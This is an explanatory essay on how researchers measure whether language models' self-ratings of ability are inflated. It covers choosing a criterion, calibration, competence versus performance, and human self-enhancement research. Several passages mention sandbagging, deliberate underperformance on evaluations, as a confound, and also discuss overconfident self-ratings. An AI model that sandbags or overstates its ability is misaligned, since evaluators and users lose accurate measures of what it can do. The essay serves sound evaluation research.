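# Defining a language model's actual ability when judging its self-ratings

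## Self-ratings, measured performance and the gap between them

A self-rating is any statement or choice by which a large language model estimates its own ability or its chance of success at a task. Many researchers report that these ratings are too high. Whether a rating is too high depends on the model's measured success rate, which varies with the tasks, the tools, the number of attempts and the marking method. The figure that a researcher compares with the self-rating is the criterion.

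Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, shows that whether a model's self-ratings look accurate can depend on the test used to measure its ability. Sánchez gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two tests and recorded the confidence, from 0 to 100, that it gave for its answers. One test was a quiz of 102 chart and table readings that took a step or two each. The model's mean confidence was 97.9, and it got 97.1% right. The other test had 41 questions about a folder of credit memos, committee minutes and similar papers, which the model searched with ordinary command-line tools. Sánchez ran each question three times. Across the 123 answers, the model's mean confidence was 98.5, and it got 82.9% right.

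If "about 98%" is taken as the model's estimate of its skill with business documents, it is accurate by the quiz score and about 15 points too high by the folder test score. The tests differ in both format and difficulty, and Sánchez warns against treating them as a matched pair. Sánchez also found in a later audit that the grading program had marked some correct answers wrong because they were written differently from the key, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so grading errors may account for some of the 15-point gap.

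### Forms of self-rating

The vaguest kind of self-rating is a general claim of competence, such as "I am good at Python", which includes no tasks, conditions or success rate. Anyone checking the claim has to choose these, and their choices largely determine how inflated it looks.

A forecast for a whole benchmark is more exact. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking rule, and the forecast is the share of those tasks that the model will solve. To get it right, a model needs a good idea of both how hard the tasks are and how skilled it is, but its forecast may draw on neither. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models forecast similar rates for their own conduct, such as how often they would give in to pushback. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted those rates about as well as asking about the model itself, so a model's forecast about itself can be a statement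 about AI systems in general.

In much of the research, a self-rating is the model's estimate of its probability of success on one task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models in advance for their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python exercises and separately had them do the exercises. In Sánchez's folder test, the rating came after the model had produced an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave the two kinds of rating separate names. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, while P(True) is the probability that one particular answer is correct. P(IK) should therefore be judged against the model's success rate over many answers to the question, and P(True) against whether that one answer is correct. Kaddour,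 Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, also took estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a coding job.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked coding models to rate their performance from 0 to 100 after a run, then compared each rating with the program's score on a set of hidden tests. A self-score of 80 is therefore an estimate of partial credit, not an 80% chance that the whole program works.

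A model's choices can also serve as self-ratings. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had models choose, before answering, between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. Barkan and colleagues offered models work contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. If the chance of success is p, the expected profit on a contract is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so accepting is profitable on average whenever p is above 50%. Suppose a model has a 60% chance on every contract and estimates it perfectly. It will accept all of them and succeed on 60%, so its acceptance rate will exceed its success rate by 40 points even though its estimates are correct. The share of tasks that a model takes on is therefore a poor substitute for its mean estimated probability of success.

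An action also has to be a real choice to count as a self-rating. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), GPT-5 submitted a code fix in all 250 runs, and 44% of the fixes passed the tests. An agent that submits a fix because the task calls for one has not necessarily estimated its chances of success. Asking for a self-rating can also change the behaviour being studied. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), first asking models a yes-or-no question about whether a tool was necessary changed their later tool use on up to nearly half of the samples.

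### How a performance figure comes about

To measure a success rate, a tester picks tasks, puts each in a prompt, runs the model, marks the outputs and averages the marks. The settings used at each step together make up the test conditions.

A model's measured performance depends partly on sampling temperature. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text from a list of weighted candidates. At a temperature near 0 it almost always picks the most likely candidate, while at 1 it draws in proportion to the weights. The same model can therefore pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so success is a rate even on a single task. Kadavath and colleagues define the true value of P(IK) as the share of correct answers at temperature 1. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) takes the same approach, using repeated answers to the original prompt. In one example,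 a model answered "not enough information" five times out of five to a question about two men in a clothing store. The official answer named one of the men, so the success rate on that item was zero.

Evaluators must also decide how to combine the runs. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports pass@1, the chance that a single fresh run solves the task, estimated from two runs. Yang and colleagues count a mathematics problem as within a model's ability if any of five attempts is right, but a multiple-choice science question only if at least three are, because guessing is easier there. They treat the number of attempts as part of the definition of what the model should predict.

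The reasoning budget is the amount of working text a model may generate before it answers. Barkan and colleagues set it to zero for the Python exercises, because a model could otherwise solve the exercise in its hidden working before giving a rating that was meant to be made in advance. Their results on those exercises therefore describe models without reasoning. The harness is the software around a model during a test. It supplies the model's tools and memory and runs the loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko use "agent" to mean the model inside its harness, so an agent's success rate measures the model and harness together.

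A test score can also mislead because of contamination or sandbagging. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It lets the model answer from memory, which raises the score and can hide an inflated self-rating. *Incident-Arena* (2026) guarded against this by planting new faults in software and cutting the agents off from code-hosting sites. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, which lowers the score and can make an accurate self-rating look inflated.

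### The gap and its two parts

Let R be a model's mean self-rating over a set of tasks, and let A(c) be its success rate on those tasks under test conditions c. The gap is

G(c) = R − A(c).

Researchers usually read a positive gap as inflation. Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. both compute this gap and call it overconfidence. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) instead uses the absolute difference, which gives the size of the error but not whether the model overrated or underrated itself.

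Now let c* be the conditions to which the question put to the model referred. Adding and subtracting A(c*) splits the gap:

G(c) = [R − A(c*)] + [A(c*) − A(c)].

The first bracket is the rating error, the difference between the rating and the success rate it estimated. The second is the mismatch of conditions, which does not include the rating.

In an invented example, a model's mean self-rating is 70%, and it solves 65% of the tasks with tools and 40% without them. If the question was about work with tools but the tester ran the model without them, the gap is 30 points, of which 5 are rating error and 25 come from the mismatch between question and test. If the question was about work without tools but the tester ran the model with them, the gap is only 5 points, although the rating is 30 points too high for the conditions in the question.

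| Question refers to work | Test runs | Gap | Rating error | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with tools | without tools | 70 − 40 = +30 | 70 − 65 = +5 | 65 − 40 = +25 |
| without tools | with tools | 70 − 65 = +5 | 70 − 40 = +30 | 40 − 65 = −25 |

The split is an identity that holds for any choice of c*, so it cannot determine which conditions are the right ones. The question has to specify them, and many questions don't. For example, "What is the chance that you will solve this?" does not mention tools or attempts. A researcher who assumes the test's conditions without saying so sets the mismatch to zero and counts the entire gap as rating error. Sánchez's folder test has less of this problem because the model was rating an answer it had just given under the test's own conditions, so a mismatch could come only from the marking.

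Both the measured score and the self-rating, R, are also less reliable than the formula makes them look. Sánchez puts the 95% interval around a score from 123 answers at roughly 7 to 8 points either way, which is too wide to detect a 5-point rating error. R varies with the instructions a model is given. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs in finished code before rating it, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points, even though the code was unchanged.

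### Calibration and discrimination

The gap compares two averages, which can agree even when the individual ratings are badly off. Calibration is stricter because it requires ratings to match success rates at every level, so a model should solve 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%. Suppose a model rates half of its tasks at 90% and the other half at 10%, and solves 50% of each half. The gap is zero, but every rating is 40 points away from the actual success rate. Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, sorts the ratings into bins and averages the absolute difference between mean rating and success rate across the bins. In this example it is 40 points.

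Discrimination is how well the ratings separate the tasks a model solves from those it fails. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two solved tasks are rated 90% and 60%, and two failed tasks are rated 70% and 40%, the solved task has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The mean rating is 65% and the success rate is 50%, a gap of +15 points. If every rating were 30 points lower, the gap would be −15, but the AUROC would still be 0.75. A model that gives every task a rating equal to its overall success rate is calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

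When a model chooses whether to attempt a problem or delegate it, its overall rate of attempts can also match its ability even though some of its individual choices are wrong. Yang and colleagues trained one model that chose to solve 82.4% of problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions to attempt or delegate were right.

Both measures face the problem of the criterion because both require deciding which answers were correct. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), automatic exact-match marking of 141 answers favoured adjusted confidence figures over the models' raw ones, but human marking of the same answers favoured the raw figures.

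### Why a positive gap is not yet evidence of a motive

A positive gap alone cannot establish that a model wishes to look capable, because several more mundane causes can produce the same number. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a somewhat similar motive, attributing high confidence to an agent's incentive to justify an action it has already committed to. That may be right, but confirming it would take evidence beyond the gap.

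Mismatched conditions can produce a gap, and so can a rating that hardly responds to difficulty. A model that always answered 80% would show a gap of +20 points on a test where it solved 60% and −15 points on a test where it solved 95%, without any change of motive. Real ratings tend in this direction. On the easiest level of one question set in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 80.5% confidence and were right 92.0% of the time, while on the hardest level their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

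The ends of the scale also limit how far a self-rating can be off in each direction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its programs and that Anthropic's Opus 5 mostly underrated its own. This may not reflect a difference in character, because Opus 5 scored 96.8% on these tasks and Sol scored 82.0%. When a program passes nearly every test, there is almost no room to rate it too high.

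Training may also play a part. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues that traces overconfidence to reward-based training, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. Models that learned from example answers tended towards calibrated confidence. A habit of sounding sure, learned because sureness earned reward, is arguably close to what people mean by wanting to look good. But treating that habit as a motive is a claim about how the model came to be, and supporting it would take training experiments, or ratings that shift when the model reviews its own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested for such a shift in a small comparison. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code fixes 23 points higher than a rival's, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own. The ratings were too high in every pairing, and self-favouring cannot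 explain why Gemini overrated its competitor's work.

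## What it means for a model to have an ability

The gap is the difference between a model's self-rating and its success rate. The success rate measures what the model did in one test, but "I can do this" is a claim about what the model is able to do, and the two can differ.

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who knows how to conjugate "swim" but slips and says "I swimmed yesterday". Similarly, listeners lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, not because they lack the grammar.

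The distinction helps avoid two errors. One is inferring ability from success. A student who cheats can pass an exam in a subject she doesn't know. The other is inferring inability from failure. Babies drop their toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they don't know that things fall. When psychologists showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared longer at floating objects than at objects resting on a surface, as if they had expected the floating ones to fall.

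Some failures do show a missing ability. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the obstacle. To get around this, researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. His failure was stronger evidence of a missing ability because the researchers had removed the most likely other explanation.

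### Why a language model's failures are easy to misread

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without the word "knowledge", which many people would not apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers who study language models ask whether a high score came from memorised answers or a shortcut, but seldom ask whether a low score came from something other than a lack of ability. Millière and Rathkopf suspect this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid crediting machines with human qualities.

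They call the neglected error auxiliary oversight. An auxiliary factor is anything outside the ability under test that lowers performance, such as an extra demand in the task. In work they cite by Hu and Frank, a model's grammar was tested by asking it which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also by checking which sentence it assigned the higher probability. The probabilities gave different and often better results, because the direct question also required the model to judge grammar explicitly. Test conditions can also differ between humans and models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

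A model may also fail because it does too little computation before answering. Geiping and colleagues built a model that refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers. One test sentence described someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the missing word after a few rounds of refinement, and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock face, can develop a general method for adding and still give wrong answers until further training removes answers they memorised earlier.

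It can be hard to tell which factors are auxiliary. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores drop and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf agree with the reply. For a self-rating, though, whether counting is auxiliary depends on which ability the rating covers. Counting errors are evidence against a claimed ability to solve shuffled-alphabet puzzles unaided, but they may not be evidence against a claimed ability to reason by analogy.

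Without a constraint like this, a researcher could explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure came from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from other parts, which often requires looking inside the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses a simpler method. It measures success on a task three times: with no help, with correct answers supplied for the steps the task depends on, and with false answers supplied for those steps. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions about charts correctly, and 85% once it has the correct readings from each chart. Most of its failures then come from reading the charts rather than from reasoning about the numbers. The method covers only the steps that the researchers list.

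The complaint that researchers neglect understated ability is also less true than it was. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe how benchmarks understate ability as well as how they overstate it. An agent able to do a task may fail a test because it encounters a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. Tests can still overstate ability, too. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns of approximate retrieval, in which a model that never saw the exact question assembles an answer from similar ones in its training data.

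### Success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition meant to avoid both errors. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across many queries when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

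Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for "trying", which here requires no will or intention. The output should change when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user has told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when 23 becomes 24, so it is no evidence that the model can add. The same reasoning excludes memorised answers, which fail on new questions.

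The definition also separates inability from refusal. Developers train models on human preferences partly so that they refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most abilities this training lowers how often a model tries and leaves its success when it tries unchanged. (Sandbagging would be a failure to try in the same sense.) If accidental successes are rare enough to ignore,

success rate = chance of trying × chance of success when trying.

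A model that tries 60% of requests and succeeds on 90% of those succeeds on 54% of all requests. If it rates itself at 90%, that rating is 36 points above its overall success rate but equal to its success rate on the requests it tries.

Harding and Sharadin's definition faces an objection when a model has been trained so thoroughly to refuse that no prompt could make it try. It seems natural to say that the model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin reply that their definition can borrow a condition from the philosophy of human action: some action by which the model would succeed must be practically available to it. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry out the action. This condition seems sound, but it makes ability a matter of degree, since a trained model may give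 those outputs a tiny probability rather than none.

The behavioural test may overstate a model's ability when used to judge self-ratings, because it discards answers that change when someone rewords the question, and such unsteady answers may be a sign of weak ability. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly and steadily, 10 wrongly but steadily, and 30 wrongly with a different answer for each rewording. Its success rate is 60%, but discarding the 30 unsteady answers raises it to 60 out of 70, or 86%, and a self-rating of 85% no longer looks inflated. Harding and Sharadin do advise caution about claims of ability when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of queries. They also accept that behaviour alone may not settle what an output is directed at, and that for some tasks, such as translation, every change to the input may matter.

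### How reliable is reliable enough

Harding and Sharadin show why reliability matters by imagining a program that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. The program could by chance produce any answer a language model could, but almost no claim about what it can do would be true. The reliability required depends on the ability. They note that a single situation in which a model produces hate speech may be cause for concern.

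*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a problem as beyond a model when the chance of success on one attempt is below about 2.3%, and as within its ability only when the chance is high enough to solve the problem reliably within a fixed computing budget. Problems in between belong to neither group. The lower threshold is a convention, and a model just below it is still likely to solve the problem if given enough attempts. At 2.3% per attempt, 100 independent attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

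The same success rate can also come from different patterns of success. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model solves on at least one attempt, and a floor, the share that it solves on every attempt. If a model attempts ten tasks four times each, and solves six every time and the other four never, its success rate, ceiling and floor are all 60%. If it instead solves six tasks three times each, three tasks twice each and one never, its success rate is still 60% (24 of 40 runs), but its ceiling is 90% and its floor is zero. A self-rating of nine tasks out of ten would then match the ceiling but far exceed the floor.

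### Which conditions count, and what "I" refers to

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires success in some set of background conditions, so they have to decide what counts as the model and what counts as background. They identify a language model with its core function, the fixed network that turns a list of word fragments into scores for the next one. Everything else is background, including the prompt, the sampling method and the output filters. They regard this division as a convention. If a piece of surrounding software stays fixed in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model.

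For agents, other researchers count the model and its harness as one system, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). This choice matters for judging self-ratings because "I can book this flight" may be true of the agent but false of the network, which has no access to a booking site without its harness. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an evaluation identify the system by name, version and, where possible, architecture, and separately record the access method, settings, tools and computing budget.

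If success under any conditions were enough, models would be credited with too many abilities, because a prompt could contain the answer and the model would only have to repeat it. Harding and Sharadin reply that such a model is repeating the answer rather than doing the task, so the requirement to "try" excludes such prompts. Conditions can also hide an ability. If a filter blocks every harmful output before a user sees it, then on their account the model keeps the general ability to produce those outputs and lacks only the ability specific to that deployment. Conversely, a model that has memorised the answers to every question its users will ever ask has the deployment-specific ability but not the general one.

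### Four candidate criteria

These distinctions leave at least four figures with which a researcher could compare a self-rating.

| Criterion | Question | What "I can do this" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Default performance | How often does the model succeed in ordinary use? | "Ask me in the usual way and I will probably succeed." |
| Expected success under stated conditions | How often does it succeed with these tools, attempts and marking rules? | "Under these conditions I have a good chance of success." |
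| Elicited performance | What is the best success rate found after a stated amount of elicitation? | "There is a way of running me that gets this done." |
| Latent ability | How demanding a task can it handle, judging from many other tasks? | "My skill is at or above the level this task demands." |

**Default performance** matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. Suppose that relying on a correct answer saves an amount S and relying on a wrong one costs an amount L. If p is the chance that the answer is correct, relying on it pays on average when pS > (1 − p)L, that is, when

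p > L / (S + L).

If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, using the model is worthwhile only if p, its probability of answering correctly, exceeds 90%. A specialist may get 95% accuracy from the model with a long, carefully tuned prompt, but that doesn't help a user whose own prompts get 70%. The test questions should also resemble the user's questions. Harding and Sharadin point out that a test of sorting film reviews should include plenty of reviews of romantic comedies if those are mostly what the model will be used to sort.

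Default performance mixes ability with willingness. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) separates capabilities, where a higher level always helps a system succeed, from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in some way and can be too strong or too weak. A tendency to refuse is a propensity, and it lowers default performance on the requests the model refuses. This is a serious problem for a researcher asking whether the model misjudges its own skill, but not for a user, who is left with an undone task whether the model is unable or unwilling to do it.

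**Expected success under stated conditions** suits that researcher better. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability this way, as "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". This definition leaves no hidden competence to dispute, and anyone can repeat the measurement. If the model is asked to rate itself under the same stated conditions, the entire gap between its rating and its measured success is rating error. A company choosing between systems can use the same figure if the stated conditions are those in which it will run them. The drawback is that a model has as many capabilities as there are protocols, and the definition provides no way to relate success under one to success under another.

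**Elicited performance** is the natural choice for risk assessment. People who want to misuse a model can rephrase a request, add tools and try again, so its success rate under ordinary use may be a poor guide to what they could get from it. Kapoor and colleagues add that what a model can do today only in favourable conditions may soon be widespread, so a best-case measurement gives institutions time to prepare. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were stored. The experiment cost about $1,000, and an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000. Few evaluators could afford to repeat such experiments hundreds of times to get an average.

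A single success shows that the task is possible. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a poor guide to a typical attempt, and that human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did itself. They recommend reporting the best case together with success per dollar or over many attempts.

Elicited performance, the best success rate testers have found so far, is also only a lower bound on the best rate that any elicitation could reach. It can therefore prove that a model underrates its best performance, but not that it overrates it. Suppose testers have reached 65%. If the model estimates its best possible success rate at 80%, its estimate is 15 points above the elicited rate, but a better prompt might raise that rate to 80% and remove the gap. If the model estimates 50%, its estimate is at least 15 points too low, sampling error aside, and more elicitation can only widen the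 gap.

**Latent ability** is useful for predicting success on untested tasks. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, treat abilities as dispositions to succeed that can show in many ways, and they want evaluations both to predict performance on tasks and to generalise to abilities. One score can't do this, because most tasks need several abilities. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, describe an agent that must find a reward hidden behind a wall, which requires it to keep track of an object it can't see, remember where the object is and navigate to it. Failure alone doesn't show which ability is missing, but if the agent succeeds on other tasks that need memory and navigation, it probably can't keep track of unseen objects.

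In a simplified example with invented numbers, a task needs two abilities, tracking hidden objects and navigation, and an agent has a 50% chance of having each, independently. An agent with every ability a task needs passes it 90% of the time, and any other agent passes 10% of the time. If the agent fails the task, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it can't track hidden objects from 50% to 64%, and does the same for navigation. If the agent then passes a task that needs only navigation, the probability that it can't track hidden objects rises to 83%, and the probability that it can't navigate drops to 17%.

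Burden and colleagues measure ability in degrees rather than as present or absent. They applied their method to 68 agents from a competition to find a reward in a simulated arena, using 69 tasks that varied the reward's size, distance and position. For navigation, their model subtracts the demands of the task from the agent's ability, allows for any bias towards left or right, and uses a logistic curve to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. It compares the agent's eyesight with the size of the reward in the same way, then multiplies the two numbers and adjusts for noise. They multiply because good navigation can't make up for failing to see the reward. They then estimate the levels of ability that best account for each agent's passes and failures.

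In item response theory, the standard approach to test scores in psychology, an estimate of ability depends on who else took the test. Burden and colleagues' method can assess an agent from its own results, but it requires many varied tasks and a sound list of what each task demands. If the list leaves out an ability that matters, the method may attribute failures to another ability or to noise. Distance and size are easy to measure in a simulated arena, but the demands of a legal question are not, so earlier work described in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* had to score them with written rubrics.

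Under this criterion, "I can do this" is a claim about the model's level of ability, so a single failure doesn't refute it. On a simple logistic curve, a model whose ability equals a task's demand has a 50% chance of success. It could therefore truthfully claim to be at the task's level and still fail half the time.

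## What research on human self-ratings says about choosing a criterion

Psychologists have compared people's self-ratings with outside standards for decades, and they disagree about which standard to use. They study self-enhancement, the tendency to hold an unrealistically positive view of oneself. The most direct way to measure it is a criterion-discrepancy measure, which compares a person's self-rating with an external benchmark, such as an IQ score, usually by subtraction. The gap between a model's self-rating and its success rate has the same form. A questionnaire that only asks people how good they are can't be used to distinguish those who boast from those who really are good. In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) reviewed 299 samples with 126,916 people and treated criterion-discrepancy measures as the best available.

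Many traits have no objective test, so researchers compare self-ratings with other people's judgements, which can also be wrong. As Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) point out, psychologists have no "God's eye" view of what a person did, only evidence about it.

### Peers and staff as judges

In 1994, Oliver John and Richard Robins studied people in a managerial group discussion. Each participant's performance was ranked by the participant, the five other group members and 11 assessment staff. Participants ranked themselves slightly too high on average, but individuals varied widely, and some ranked themselves much too low. Taylor and colleagues (2003) report that those who overrated themselves scored higher on measures of narcissism.

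Two panels are useful because they have different weaknesses. Peers took part in the discussion and may have had friends or rivals in it, while staff only watched. Dufner and colleagues add that people who know someone tend to form a generally good or bad impression of them, which affects their ratings of particular skills. Suppose a woman ranks herself second of six, her peers also rank her second, and the staff rank her fourth. Her self-ranking is accurate if the criterion is the peer ranking, but two places too high if it is the staff ranking.

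The scale can also affect whether people rate themselves too high or too low. Nobody can be generous to everyone in a ranking, because moving one person up moves another down. In *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation*, participants who rated themselves by score put themselves too low, while those who used ranks put themselves too high.

The rank people give themselves also depends on how well they know the competition. Moore and Small (2007) argue that people usually know more about their own results than about other people's, so they guess that others' results were less extreme than their own. Suppose everyone scores 90 on an easy quiz, knows it, and guesses that the others averaged 80. Everyone then claims to be above average without overrating their own score. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 20 and guesses that the others averaged 30, everyone claims to be below average. Similarly,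 a model that rates itself "better than most coding models" may estimate its own success rate correctly but underestimate the other models' rates.

### Separating self-favouring from leniency

Some people rate everyone highly, themselves included. *Self as the Target and the Perceiver* (Kwan, Diaz and colleagues, 2011) describes a method that separates this leniency from a special generosity towards oneself. In its example, a singer named Avani calls her own audition terrible and her friends' auditions worse, but the judges give her 10 out of 10. She self-enhances when her self-rating is compared with her ratings of her friends, but underrates herself when it is compared with the judges' score.

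The method splits a self-rating into four parts:

self-rating = group average + perceiver effect + target effect + unique self-view.

The perceiver effect is how far a person's ratings of others are above the group average. The target effect is how far others' ratings of her are above that average. The unique self-view is what remains of her self-rating after subtracting the group average and both effects, and Kwan and colleagues count only this part as self-enhancement.

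In an invented example, the group average is 5. A woman rates herself 8 and rates the others 7 on average, while the others rate her 6. Her perceiver effect is 2 (7 − 5) and her target effect is 1 (6 − 5), so her unique self-view is 8 − 5 − 2 − 1 = 0. She rates herself 1 point above her rating of others and 2 points above their rating of her, but she shows no special favour to herself. Her self-rating is above the group average because she is lenient towards everyone and the others think well of her.

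Leising and colleagues (2016) made the comparison fairer by giving everyone the same people to judge. They filmed 201 participants doing 17 tasks, such as telling a joke and explaining the word "symmetry". Each participant then rated the film of themselves and films of the same four strangers, and the same four judges rated all 201 participants. The bias score calculated from these ratings predicted participants' self-ratings of intelligence as accurately as their test scores did. But controlling for the bias did not make the self-ratings predict measured intelligence any better.

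Researchers could apply this design to language models by having each model rate the same set of transcripts. This would help explain inflated ratings, since a model may overrate AI systems in general, as the forecasts in *Strangers to Themselves* suggest. But it would not make the ratings safe to rely on. If a model predicts it will solve 80% of tasks and solves 60%, a user who relied on that prediction is no better off because the model overrates its competitors equally.

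### Bias and error

A person who claims to be better than average may be right. In *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error*, Heck and Krueger object that most measures mix true claims with false ones because they place people on one scale from modest to boastful. They instead sort people into four groups. Hits claim to be above average and are, while false alarms claim to be above average but aren't. Misses are above average but claim to be below, and correct rejections are below average and say so. In their earlier research, roughly half of the participants claimed to be above average, but only a minority were wrong.

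Whether a self-rating is accurate depends on which claim is being judged, as Heck and Krueger's own example shows. Enzo rates his intelligence at 8 out of 10 and other people's at 5, and his peers rate him at 7. Heck and Krueger compare him to a false alarm because 8 is higher than 7. But if the average person is a 5, his claim to be smarter than average is a hit, and he is wrong only about how much smarter he is.

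The same sorting works for a model that says whether it can solve each task, and it gives information that the gap leaves out. Suppose a model says it can solve 70 of 100 tasks and solves 60, including 55 of the 70 it claimed. It has 55 hits, 15 false alarms, 5 misses and 25 correct rejections. The gap is only 10 points, but a user who acts on the model's claims needs to know that 15 of the 70 were false.

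### Difference scores and residual scores

A difference score is the self-rating minus the benchmark score. The main alternative is a residual score, for which a researcher fits a line that predicts self-ratings from benchmark scores across a group, then measures how far each person's self-rating lies above or below the line. The two methods can rank people differently by how much they inflate their self-ratings.

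Suppose that in some group the line is

predicted self-rating = 40 + 0.3 × test score.

| | Test score | Self-rating | Difference score | Predicted self-rating | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 52 | +22 | 49 | +3 |
| Ben | 70 | 68 | −2 | 61 | +7 |

Ana overrates herself by 22 points, but people with her score usually overrate themselves by a similar amount. Ben slightly underrates himself, yet he rates himself higher than most people with his score.

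Residual scores average zero across the group by construction, so they can't show whether the group as a whole overrates itself. They also depend on which models are in the group. Adding three new models to the study would change a model's residual even if its ratings and answers stayed the same. The difference score is the right measure of whether a model rates itself too highly, while the residual measures whether it rates itself higher than other models that perform equally well.

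Difference scores cause trouble when researchers correlate them with something else. Because a difference score subtracts the benchmark from the self-rating, anything that rises with the benchmark will tend to fall as the difference score rises. If models with larger difference scores invent more false citations, the explanation may simply be that weaker models invent more citations and also have larger difference scores. *Enhanced versus simply positive* (Humberg et al., 2018) proposes entering the self-rating and the benchmark separately in the analysis. With this method, many reported effects of self-enhancement turned out to be effects of a positive self-view alone, whether or not it was accurate.

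### The regression effect

Test scores contain luck. People who score very low on a test have usually been unlucky as well as weak, and would do somewhat better on a second test of the same kind. Psychologists call the average a person would get over many such tests the true score. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from differences in true scores rather than luck. Under the usual assumptions,

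expected true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average).

Take a group that averages 50 on a test with a reliability of 0.6. For people who scored 30, the expected true score is

50 + 0.6 × (30 − 50) = 38.

For example, people who scored 30 on a test might have an expected true score of 38. If they all know their true scores and report them exactly, their self-ratings will average 38, and they will appear to overrate themselves by 8 points. If people who scored 70 have an expected true score of 62, they will appear to underrate themselves by 8 points, even though their self-ratings are just as accurate.

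A second test removes the illusory gap. If the researcher selects the low scorers with the first test and computes the gap with the second, the low scorers average 38 on the second test and the gap is zero. The error arises with a single test because the same unlucky score both puts people in the low group and serves as the measure of their ability.

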